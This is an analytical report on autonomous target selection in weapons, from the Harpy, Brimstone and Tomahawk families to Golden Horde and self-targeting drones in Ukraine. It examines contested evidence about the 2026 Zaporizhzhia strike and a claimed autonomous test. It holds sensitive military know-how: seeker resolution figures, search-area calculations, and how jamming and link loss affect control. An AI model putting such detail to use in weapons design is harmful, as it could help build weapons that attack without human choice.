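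The Harop, a later weapon from the same family, brought back the option of having an operator choose targets, but it can also attack without one. A person was reportedly in the loop for its 2016 strikes in Nagorno-Karabakh. How often its users rely on each mode is unknown.

The Harpy NG, another successor, still attacks radars, as the original did. It can fly for nine hours, which is probably longer than the original could, although published figures for the older weapon vary too widely to show how much longer. During a longer search, more radars could switch on after launch, when the crew can know nothing about them.

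The Mini Harpy reportedly attacks radars by itself but needs human guidance when it uses its camera. The limits of recognition software may explain the difference. Boulanin says that false detections rise significantly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. A sensor can compare a transmitting radar's signal with a list, but a truck parked among other trucks is much harder to distinguish.

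The first weapons in this family selected their own targets. The radar-hunting models still do, and some newer models also let a person select the target.

### Brimstone

Whether the crew or the missile selects the target can vary from one use of Britain's Brimstone to the next. In its radar mode, the missile searches an area the crew has assigned. If the crew knows only that enemy tanks may be in that area, the missiles select the targets, and Gulf News reports that they can share targets with one another.

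On 16 September 2011, British aircraft fired two dozen Brimstones at a group of Libyan tanks that were shelling civilians, and destroyed at least eight. The crews had found the tanks and decided to attack them, so people selected the group. If the missiles used their radar mode, as the article implies, the missiles determined which tank each would hit. Under the American directive, such an attack counts as human target selection, as does dropping a sensor-fuzed weapon on a known column.

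In the laser mode of the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a person marks one vehicle, so it is clear who chose the target. But someone has to keep the laser on the vehicle, which makes it slow to attack many vehicles at once.

Britain may have added the laser so that a person could mark the target, since recognition software is weak in cluttered surroundings, or so that crews could attack things missing from the missile's library of armoured vehicles, such as a pickup truck with a gun on it. The laser does both, and the official reason is unverified. The newer missile offers more human choice than the radar mode alone and keeps the older way of attacking.

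### Two American weapons that never entered service

The United States also developed weapons that would have searched for targets on land, but decided not to field them. Gubrud says the Pentagon cancelled one of them, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), in 2005 amid concerns about its reliability, controllability and legality. Work similarly attributes the decision to defense leaders' fear that the weapon would hit the wrong thing. Gubrud campaigns against such weapons and Work wants software to do more of the identifying, so their broad agreement makes this explanation somewhat more credible. However, neither man's account is an official record of the decision.

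Tacit Rainbow was an American weapon designed to loiter and attack radars, much as the Harpy does. The United States never deployed it, and Scharre and Horowitz, who mention it alongside LOCAAS, give no reason. The controversy over automated targeting that helped end other early loitering weapons may have contributed, but so may cost or technical problems.

LOCAAS is evidence that a military can build a weapon that selects targets and still reject it, but not that the rejection will last. Gubrud thinks attitudes have changed since 2005, and points to rising spending on weapons that find and hit targets without human intervention.

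### Weapons in tests and combat in 2025

The AARGM-ER (AGM-88G) is a new American missile for attacking radars, descended from the HARM. According to FlightGlobal, it succeeded in one of three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal year 2025. The Pentagon expects it to become operational early in fiscal year 2027.

The new missile's name implies a longer range, which matters to the argument that the HARM's short flight forces its crew to fire at a known radar. If the new missile flies farther at the same speed, it will have more time to find a radar that nobody chose. If it also flies faster, its flight time may hardly change. Crews will probably still fire it at a known radar, because it is built for range and is not advertised as able to loiter, but its flight time and search behaviour are unverified.

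StormBreaker, a 250-pound American glide bomb, has made it easier for people to change their minds after release, because controllers in the air or on the ground can update its target or abort the attack. It can also hit moving targets in bad weather. The bomb reached the F-15E in 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that American aircraft used it against Houthi sites in Yemen in 2025.

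Some new versions of a weapon don't change who selects the target. The U.S. Navy has finished flight-testing a Harpoon Block II missile updated to replace obsolete parts. DVIDS's *U.S. Navy completes final flight test Harpoon Block II obsolescence update* describes three flights that tested the missile's guidance and its ability to hit a moving ship and a target on land. None of this requires a change in who selects the target.

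All three weapons are American, so we can't infer from them how Russian, Chinese or Iranian designers have changed theirs. This gap is serious because those countries work under different rules and may accept different risks. Much of the recent evidence from outside the United States and its allies concerns small drones in Ukraine, whose designers have separate reasons for automating the end of a flight.

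### Which way the families moved

| Version | Date | New automation | Who selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | 1982 to 1990s | Searches for a ship by radar | Crew picks a ship, but the missile may find another |
| Tomahawk Block IV | 2004 | Waits over an area, changes course on command | A person |
| Maritime Strike Tomahawk | Still planned in 2021 | Seeker for moving ships | Probably a person; unknown if updates stop |
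| JASSM-ER | In tests by 2013 | Follows a programmed route | A person |
| LRASM | First test 2013, on Air Force aircraft 2019 | Finds and identifies a ship within a group | People in the August 2013 test; unknown in service |
| Harpy | In service by 2015 | Searches for radars | The weapon |
| Harop | In combat by 2016 | Unclear; can attack alone | An operator in 2016, reportedly; the weapon in its other mode |
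| Harpy NG | By 2017 | Longer search for radars | The weapon |
| Mini Harpy | By 2023 | Attacks radars alone | The weapon for radars, a person when using the camera |
| Brimstone, radar mode | In combat by 2011 | Searches an area for armoured vehicles | The missile, unless the crew has picked a group |
| Brimstone, laser mode | By 2017 | Steers to a laser spot | A person |
| LOCAAS | Cancelled 2005 | Searches for tanks and similar targets | The weapon |
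| Tacit Rainbow | Never in service | Waits for radars | The weapon |
| StormBreaker | 2020, in combat in Yemen 2025 | Hits moving targets in bad weather | A person |
| AARGM-ER | Tests in fiscal year 2025 | Unverified | Probably a person |

The Harpy and Brimstone families moved toward human selection, but only in the sense that later versions gave people a way to choose the target, which earlier versions lacked. The Tomahawk family moved the same way up to 2004, but the maritime strike version may partly reverse that change. LRASM is the only one of the four that may have moved toward machine selection, and the public evidence doesn't establish that it did.

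Whether LRASM moved target selection toward the machine depends on which older missile it is compared with. The JASSM-ER flew to a place that people had picked, so a missile that finds its own ship looks like a step toward machine selection. The Navy's earlier long-range anti-ship missile, a version of the Tomahawk, might hit whatever ship its radar found. Compared with that, a missile that can recognise one particular warship would be more likely to hit the ship the crew chose, even though it automates far more.

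The Tomahawk result is just as sensitive to how the missiles are grouped. It shows target selection moving toward people only if the anti-ship and land-attack missiles count as one line. The land-attack missile alone shows no such change, because people have always chosen its targets, and there was no anti-ship version for a generation.

The starting points also favour the conclusion that people are gaining control over target selection. The earliest versions of the Harpy and the anti-ship Tomahawk could already search for targets, so later versions could shift little more of the selection to the machine. A family that began under close human control could only stay the same or shift selection toward the machine. The Switchblade would be a better test of whether people are losing the choice, because operators flew its earlier versions for most of the mission and picked the target themselves.

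Choosing different American missiles to compare could also change the balance. The Center for Public Integrity describes the Army's Joint Air-to-Ground Missile as able to "pick out vehicles to attack without human say-so", and reports that the Pentagon asked for 1,051 of them in a single budget request. Including it would add a recent weapon to those that select their own targets, if crews use it to search for vehicles and not just to hit ones they have already found.

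## What in-flight retargeting links change

The Tomahawk Block IV and the StormBreaker bomb each have an in-flight retargeting link, a data connection through which someone can give the weapon a new target or cancel its attack after launch. The last human decision before impact can come long after the weapon has left the ship or aircraft. But a link doesn't guarantee that a person makes that decision, because software can send the new target and the connection can fail before anyone has picked one.

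### What passes over a link

In 2006, the U.S. Air Force and Navy were planning a joint network for their weapons. *Multi-Mode Precision Strike Weapons* (2006), a briefing by the consultancy Whitney, Bradley & Brown on how to hit moving targets, lists what the two services wanted the network to carry: updates to a target's position, new targets, the weapon's own position, evidence of what it hit, and orders to abort.

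A position update and a new target can look identical as messages, because both may be a set of coordinates. But a position update keeps the missile on the ship the crew picked before launch, while a new target replaces that ship.

Some links also send back pictures from the weapon's sensor, so an operator can look at the object in view, mark it, pick another or stop the attack. The 2006 briefing warns that identifying a target among other objects remains a problem if no person is looking through such a link.

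How much a picture helps depends on when it becomes clear. By the briefing's figures, an infrared image needs about 2 pixels across a vehicle for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, but 16 to identify it, such as telling an enemy T-80 tank from an American M1A1. The briefing's hypothetical seeker, with a field of view 12 degrees wide, covers a strip of ground 1,900 feet wide from 9,000 feet, but only 210 feet wide from 1,000 feet.

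Suppose the seeker's image is 640 pixels wide. From 9,000 feet, a tank 11 feet across fills about 4 pixels, so the operator can see that something is there but not what it is. The tank reaches 16 pixels at about 2,100 feet. A bomb diving at 250 metres a second hits the ground two and a half seconds later, which gives the operator almost no time to act on the clearer image. A small drone diving at 30 metres a second takes about 21 seconds to cover the same distance. A zoom lens would make the tank recognisable sooner but would show less of the ground around it.

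When a link carries only coordinates, nobody sees the view from the weapon, but a person can still make a well-informed choice using another source, such as video from a drone. The briefing reports that GPS-guided weapons, which cannot detect a truck themselves, directly hit one moving at more than 30 miles an hour. Other aircraft tracked the truck, and a link passed its changing position to the weapons. If a person picked that truck, a person selected the target, even though the weapons sent back no picture. Without that picture, however, nobody can catch a problem visible only from the weapon, such as a bus that has pulled up beside the truck.

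### Finding a ship that has moved

A position update during flight narrows the area in which a missile has to look for a moving ship. In an illustrative case, the ship moves at 30 knots (about 56 kilometres an hour), and the missile flies 500 kilometres toward it at 900 kilometres an hour, which takes 33 minutes, before switching on its seeker. With no update, the ship may by then be anywhere within about 31 kilometres of where the crew last located it. If an update arrives one minute before the seeker turns on, the ship can be no more than about 0.9 kilometres from the reported position.

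The area to search, π × (speed × time)², is proportional to the square of the position's age, so a position 33 times more recent reduces the area by a factor of about 1,100. The expected number of other ships that the seeker could pick falls by the same factor. The table assumes a busy stretch of sea with one such ship per 1,000 square kilometres.

| Age of the last known position when the seeker turns on | Radius | Area to search | Other ships expected |
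|---|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes (no update) | 31 km | 3,000 km² | 3 |
| 11 minutes | 10 km | 330 km² | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 0.9 km | 2.7 km² | 0.003 |

Without an update, other ships in the area outnumber the crew's target by three to one, but after a fresh update, another ship will be there in about one of every 370 shots.

The middle row could describe a missile that receives a last-minute update based on a satellite image that is already ten minutes old. The relevant time is when somebody last observed the ship, which can be much earlier than the time of the message. If the reported position is also wrong by up to 2 kilometres, the smallest circle grows to a radius of 2.9 kilometres and ten times the area. However, a ship that holds a steady course is easier to find than the circle suggests.

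An update also has to describe the right ship. When two vessels cross paths in a crowded strait, a radar operator or tracking software may follow the wrong one afterwards, and the link then guides the missile to a ship that nobody chose, even if the position data is accurate.

### The case that links restore a choice

A crew that fires a fire-and-forget missile at a ship cannot change their decision after launch, even if a ferry comes alongside the ship. With a retargeting link, the crew can help the missile find the ship they chose, call off the attack, or send the missile to a different target.

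The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing, and a missile with no link can only end the attack.

As Scharre and Horowitz note, nobody could ever recall a slingstone. But earlier weapons had such short flights that little could change between the choice of target and the impact. Long-range missiles fly for longer, so more can change. A retargeting link can restore that short gap by letting someone choose a target, or confirm a choice, shortly before impact.

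In-flight retargeting links are the best argument against treating each new generation of missiles as a loss of human choice, but the argument holds only for attacks in which the link works and somebody uses it.

### When the link fails

An enemy can jam a radio link, as both sides do in Ukraine. A ship's antenna also loses its direct line to a missile skimming the waves after a few tens of kilometres, so a longer flight depends on an aircraft or satellite to relay messages. Crews may choose not to transmit, because a radio signal can give away their position.

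The effect of a lost message depends on what the message was. If position updates stop arriving, the search area starts growing again. If an abort order is lost, the attack goes ahead, but a weapon that needs permission to attack does not attack if that permission never arrives.

Over a good connection, a weapon that attacks unless the operator stops it can look the same as one that attacks only if the operator approves, because the operator can prevent any attack with either. If the link fails, the operator can no longer stop the first weapon from attacking.

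### Launching before anyone has chosen

A link also makes it practical to launch a weapon without a target and pick one later. Militaries have a strong reason to do this, because a missile that is still on its launcher when scouts report a mobile target may arrive too late. The 2006 briefing cites a U.S. Army study's forecast that half of the most mobile targets would stay in place for less than 45 minutes. Aircrews already frequently take off without knowing what kind of target they will attack, according to a 2018 report by the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

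Scharre and Horowitz's test, whether the person launching a weapon knows its specific target, works for weapons without retargeting links. A cruise missile that circles until an officer sends it coordinates would fail their test at launch, but the officer still selects what it hits, probably with more recent information than a crew that chose the target half an hour earlier.

However, launching first has two drawbacks. A commander who is unsure about a target can keep a missile that is still on its launcher, but one in the air will run out of fuel whether or not it hits anything. That may make a doubtful target seem worth attacking.

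The other drawback is that a missile can lose contact before anyone has assigned it a target. Suppose a commander launches ten missiles without targets and the links to two of them fail. Those two can attack only something their software finds or a fallback target that planners loaded earlier, whereas a fire-and-forget missile would at least have a target that its crew had picked.

### Golden Horde

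A weapon can also receive its new target from another weapon. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested this in a programme called Golden Horde, which grew out of an abandoned plan for cooperating cruise missiles. *AFRL's New Goal*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who ran the Air Force's weapons programmes in 2019, on the original idea. In his example, two missiles reach a target four minutes ahead of two others, destroy it, and signal this to the second pair, which can then go to "Target B". At 900 kilometres an hour, the second pair would still be 60 kilometres from the first target.

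AFRL fitted a radio and a processor to the Small Diameter Bomb, an existing guided bomb. Before a mission, planners load a set of "plays", which are group behaviours the bombs can adopt under certain conditions. Trimble's *Small Bombs, Jet-Powered Decoys To Demo Semi-Autonomy* reports that if air defences shoot down one weapon, the others consult the plays and redistribute the targets. They can also send two weapons at the same target and divert the second if the first succeeds. Normally, each weapon has a single preset target.

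AFRL carried out three flight tests:

- On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs. AFRL (2021) reports that their seekers detected a GPS jammer, which the preset rules ranked below other targets, and that the bombs then identified the two with the highest priority. Because of a faulty software load, the guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs hit a "failsafe target location".
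- On 19 February 2021, four bombs identified what AFRL calls a "pop-up target", divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times.
- On 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs. AFRL (2021) says a ground station sent the group an update in flight, directing it to a new high-priority target. Two bombs struck one location together, and two more made coordinated attacks on separate targets.

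Eglin Air Force Base, whose squadrons ran the tests, says in *Golden Horde completes final test flight* that the bombs in the last flight struck every planned target.

### Whether the bombs chose their targets

Golden Horde's developers give two different reasons for calling it semi-autonomous. AFRL's *Golden Horde Colosseum* says the weapons attack only targets or specific groups that a person selected during mission planning, which matches the American directive's definition. The other reason, reported by Trimble, is that the bombs cannot depart from their list of plays. That does not show who selects the target, because a Harpy cannot depart from its programmed rules either, and it still picks radars that nobody has chosen.

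If AFRL's first reason holds, people listed the possible targets and the bombs chose which ones to hit. The longer the list, the less of the choice remains with people. With four bombs and four listed targets, the planners have decided what will be hit. With six listed targets there are 15 possible sets of four, and with 20 there are 4,845. Planners who list 20 targets also know that most of the targets will not be hit, so they have less reason to check each one carefully just before launch.

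When an officer sends a weapon a new target in flight, someone can check recent information first. A link between weapons does not update the human choice of target in this way. If one bomb redirects another to Target B, the last person to consider Target B may have done so hours earlier, during planning.

The pop-up target in the second test is harder to reconcile with AFRL's description. The bombs' seekers were built to find GPS jammers, so the target may have been a jammer that test staff switched on during the flight. AFRL doesn't say whether planners had listed that jammer in advance. If they had, a person selected it. If the rules instead covered any jammer in the area, the bombs found and ranked an object that nobody had picked, much as a Harpy does.

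The test range's staff presumably chose the target that the ground station sent as an update in the third test. AFRL, however, valued the test because it showed that the bombs could connect to a planned network joining sensors and weapons across the American armed services. Software on such a network could generate coordinates and forward them without review, and the bombs would receive the same message as if an officer had chosen the target.

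The Air Force never put the bombs into service. It had already dropped plans for a cooperating decoy to fly with them, and in June 2021 General Arnold Bunch, head of the command that develops weapons, said Golden Horde would not become a formal acquisition programme for the time being. Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* reports that further work moved to a computer simulation environment called the Colosseum. Bunch thought parts of the technology might go into other weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program*. In a streamed interview in November 2022, reported by the same magazine, a senior official said Golden Horde was "coming to closure" and that its lessons would feed into the Colosseum and a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters.

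Golden Horde shows that bombs can redistribute targets in flight, at least in small numbers on a test range, but it does not show that any military lets them do so in combat.

### Similar projects in 2026

Companies have since announced weapons that cooperate in similar ways. Shield AI (2026), an American maker of piloting software, says it and the manufacturer Destinus tested in-flight target updates in Segovia, Spain, using an interceptor drone in place of the Ruta, a jet-powered strike weapon. The final manoeuvre was automatic but began "on operator command". It is unclear from the announcement whether the operator approved a specific object or only allowed the manoeuvre to begin. The companies plan to move the software to the Ruta in Ukraine and have several Rutas coordinate strikes with a reconnaissance drone.

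*Autonomy software integrated into uncrewed launched-effects system by AV* (Taylor, 2026) describes a plan for groups of Mayhem 10 drones to search for, track and attack targets together under one operator's supervision. Each drone can fly for more than 50 minutes and beyond 100 kilometres. If ten drones each found a possible target every five minutes, the operator would have an average of 30 seconds to assess each target. At that pace, the operator could easily end up approving targets without properly checking them, even with a perfect link. So far the companies have described only a demonstration against simulated threats.

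A weapon can have a working link to a person and still choose its own target, as a Swedish demonstration in January 2026 shows most clearly. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a small BAE Systems drone that found several objects on a snow-covered test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and started it. The drone stayed connected throughout, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. BAE's release about the event doesn't mention the strike.

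### What a link proves

A link is good evidence that a person selected the target when someone used it to pick or confirm the specific object the weapon hit, and had enough information to tell that object from others nearby. An antenna on the weapon shows only that someone could have chosen the target.

For attacks in which contact fails, the answer depends on the weapon's default:

| What the weapon does when contact is lost | Who selected what it hits |
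|---|---|
| Continues to the last target a person sent | A person, though the choice may be out of date |
| Attacks a fallback target that planners loaded | A person, before launch |
| Flies to an empty area or destroys itself | Nobody, because it attacks nothing |
| Searches for anything that matches a stored description | The weapon |

Continuing to the last target is harder if the target moves, because the missile in the ship example would have to search a growing area. It would still be carrying out the crew's choice if it could recognise that ship, or if it stopped searching once the area became too large.

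The U.S. Department of Defense's original 2012 directive, since replaced, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapons would not select and attack new targets on their own if communications were lost. This rule keeps the choice of target with people, but it also means that an enemy who can jam the link can stop any attack for which nobody has yet picked a target. The more often an enemy manages this, the more a military gains from letting the weapon search for targets itself when it loses the link.

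## Drones that lose their radio link in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine routinely lose their radio link because both armies jam them, flooding the frequencies they use with noise. Most of these drones need the link from launch to impact. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by hand into a vehicle, a trench or a person, using video from its camera. If the link fails too early, the drone usually hits nothing.

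Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A change in who picks their targets would therefore affect most strikes in the war.

### Why both armies want drones to guide themselves

Hills and the curve of the Earth also block radio signals, so a drone can lose contact as it descends toward its target, when the pilot most needs to see. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Russia has fitted image-tracking software to some of its Molniya drones, partly to keep them on course after the link fails at low altitude. The Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft that Russian forces build near the front.

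Both armies also target each other's drone pilots. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week during a campaign by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. That is an extreme case, but Ukraine has few people to replace lost operators. The same piece says that Ukrainian frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and CSIS estimates that a strike by one FPV drone takes three to six people.

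Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until mid-2026, said the country "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". His first goal was to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his eventual goal was for drones to need no operators.

Moving pilots to a distant city protects them but makes the drone depend on a longer connection. Software that takes over when the connection fails solves the jamming problem, but a pilot may still have to fly the drone most of the way from near the front. A drone that needs nobody after launch deals with both problems, which explains why both armies are interested in the idea but doesn't show how far either has gone with it.

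### From a piloted drone to one that searches

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone finds the target, selects it and steers the drone all the way to it. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software tracks it from one video frame to the next and steers the drone toward it in the last part of the flight, even if the link drops.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and covers the war up to about the start of 2025. It says the range at which software could recognise a target grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in 10 seconds and 2 kilometres in 67. If the link fails just after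 the pilot marks a truck 2 kilometres away, the drone flies for more than a minute with nobody able to call off the attack. The pilot has still selected the truck, just as a pilot selects a target by locking a missile onto it before launch.

The same study reports that drones able to navigate by themselves, including on the final approach, succeed around 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for drones without that ability. Units that used to need eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two. The two claims are consistent, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means about 1.3. But some of the people interviewed sell this software, and Ukrainian forces expected such drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, an easier standard than hitting a chosen point on a tank.

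In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equivalent to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Terminal guidance has become much more common since. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, describes its adoption among Ukrainian units as widespread. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, says both sides use it at scale, though neither source gives a count.

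Some software, either on board the drone or at a headquarters, also proposes targets that no person has noticed. According to The Cipher Brief, a Ukrainian program called Avengers, which analyses video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. That is about one every 50 seconds. People still validate the targets and assign weapons to them, so a person selects what the weapon hits, but at that rate they could end up approving targets without really checking them. Ukraine uses such software routinely. Gwara Media (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, told the news outlet DOU that Ukrainian specialists concentrate on searching reconnaissance images for things the enemy has hidden.

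Automated navigation is different from automated target selection, though headlines often conflate the two. Ukraine's American-designed Hornet drone can apparently fly itself once it is over Russian-held territory, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). That does not establish whether a person or the drone's software chooses which truck to hit.

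To make a drone that proposes targets select them itself, its makers don't need to add a new camera; they only have to let it attack without waiting for the operator's answer. Beskrestnov gives the example of a drone told to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The operator specifies the direction and the type of building, and the drone selects which warehouse to attack.

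Russia has at least two drones that reportedly work this way: the V2U, in combat since February 2025, and a version of the Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Fedorov told The New York Times that Ukraine has tested its own system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

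The number of these drones in use is uncertain. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Russia had begun deploying the new Molniyas "en masse" around that city. She also reports that autonomous target selection was in the initial stages of combat testing on both sides, which is hard to reconcile with mass deployment. Six days later, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the first confirmed interception of a new Molniya, and said that up to ten Molniyas a day, counting all kinds, were flying toward Zaporizhzhia.

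Beskrestnov also said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). That would be about 1,000 a day along the whole front, but the figure includes ordinary Molniyas as well as self-targeting ones. On the most cautious reading, Russia was experimenting with self-targeting drones in combat by mid-2026 and could expand their use quickly because the Molniya is so cheap.

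CSIS's 2026 paper appears similarly inconsistent. It says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". This may be partly because CSIS defines end-to-end autonomy strictly, as a drone's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it. Beskrestnov's warehouse drone falls well short of that, yet it selects its own target. The lack of end-to-end autonomy is therefore poor evidence that people are choosing what gets hit.

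### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southeastern Ukraine. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station. Once it was close, software chose the exact object to strike, "most likely propane tanks", which it had learned to recognise from training images. Kramer attributes this to Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city.

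| Finding | Who vouches for it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no control antennas | Ukrainian officials and investigators | Nobody steered the drones by radio, though a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no control antenna either |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian air defence officials | The same |
| A Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer | Ukrainian officials; Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs | The drones could analyse images on board |
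| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drones navigated by landmarks, along a route that people had prepared |
| Code listing types of object to attack | Ukrainian officials and experts | The software could pick out objects such as propane tanks |

Whether a drone finds its own targets or follows one a pilot has marked depends mainly on its code, and the computer looks the same from outside in either case. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the same computer can serve other purposes. Litnarovych, in *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, describes one in a long-range Russian drone, where Ukrainian intelligence believed it might handle target recognition or terminal guidance.

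Everyone known to have read the code works for or with Ukraine, which has an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. They had the wreckage, and their account may be true, but nobody appears to have published the code for others to check. Nvidia identified a product from photographs but did not confirm what the product did.

It is also unclear which drone the evidence came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact test drones. The Insider mentions only computers from the wreckage of other drones. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two recovered drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. Since about six drones flew together, a module recovered from this attack could have come from one of the others.

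Nobody outside the investigation can say what the software had in view when the drone crashed. The drone failed to get past an apartment building and never reached the gas station, so the crash site doesn't show what it had picked as a target. That may be why Kramer writes "most likely".

Press accounts often went beyond the evidence. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described deaths "without a human in the loop". An AI-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". Kramer's sources say that people chose the station, and the drone did not hit it.

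If Kramer's account is right, the operators selected the target in the sense used throughout this comparison of weapons. They picked one gas station, and the software picked a part of it, which Tom's Hardware calls the "final aim point". That seems a better description than "target". Similarly, a person who fires a missile at a ship has chosen the ship even if the seeker steers for the bridge. If each tank at the station counts as a separate object, the strike is still comparable to dropping a sensor-fuzed weapon on a known column of vehicles, where the crew selects the group.

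This conclusion depends on how large an area the software searched around the station. A search within 100 metres of the programmed point would cover about 0.03 square kilometres and probably include only the chosen station. If the search extended a kilometre from that point, it would cover 3.1 square kilometres of a city, which could contain other stations and private gas tanks. A drone that attacked the first match in the larger area would be selecting its own target. The stored terrain pictures might resolve the question, because a route that ended at one station would suggest that planners had chosen it, but the published descriptions don't include that detail.

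Other strikes fit either explanation. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming its experimental drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Gwara Media reports that V2U drones attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May. Planners could have specified each station, or sent the drones over a district to find one. Zaporizhzhia's defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse recognition software. They evidently believe the software looks for tanks, but the sheeting would make sense whether planners or the drones chose the target.

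Neither a person nor a machine seems to have selected the three people who died, although Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said after the strike that "machines are making decisions to strike". The victims were near where a drone failed to clear a building, and a pilot with a bad connection might have hit the same wall. The strike is good evidence that Russia is willing to fly armed drones over a city with nobody able to call them off, but weaker evidence that software chose what to attack.

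### The reported test of ten drones

A Ukrainian test made public a month before the strike would be a much clearer case of machine selection if it happened as described. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center and supplied the technology. He spoke to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event, and the magazine published its report on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

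Kokhanovskyy said a military unit sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked whatever it recognised. The unit had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

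The drones selected their targets, if the test is what a person had picked out at the last human decision. The unit chose an area, and the software found whatever was in it. Nobody had picked a particular soldier or truck, or a group that scouts had already located.

The date of the test is approximate. Kokhanovskyy said it took place two years earlier, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) interprets this as around mid-2024. He also said it happened during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's best-known counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, so either he meant a smaller attack or the test was earlier than reported.

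The evidence of deaths is indirect. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that there is no video of the attack. The unit later sent piloted drones over the area and concluded from what they saw that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Bodies and wrecked vehicles are common on an active front, and artillery or other drones could have been responsible. A comparison with video from just before the launch would help, but nobody has released one.

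Kokhanovskyy was not an eyewitness either. He told New Scientist that he did not oversee the test himself, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. He has a commercial interest in showing that his technology works, and he wants Ukraine to relax its restrictions on autonomous attacks. But he was describing something that those restrictions appear to forbid, and he did not claim that the army had adopted it. He said it was a single test that nobody had repeated on a larger scale.

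The claim became firmer as others repeated it. "A couple of soldiers" became two in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which says a manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths but then adds "if true". Glavcom's version says "several". All these reports trace back to the same man at the same press event, so they don't corroborate one another.

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* presents both cases as signs that people are already giving up parts of the targeting process. That is fair if steering and the choice of aim point count as parts of it. The Ukrainian test is the stronger example of people giving up target selection itself, but the evidence for it is weaker, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia at least had wreckage and code to examine.

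### Ways to keep a pilot in control

A drone can also escape jamming by trailing a thin glass fibre that carries commands from the pilot and video back. It emits no radio signal for jammers to disrupt or radio detectors to find. The pilot can see the target until impact, and so has more control than the pilot of a radio drone that loses its signal in the final dive.

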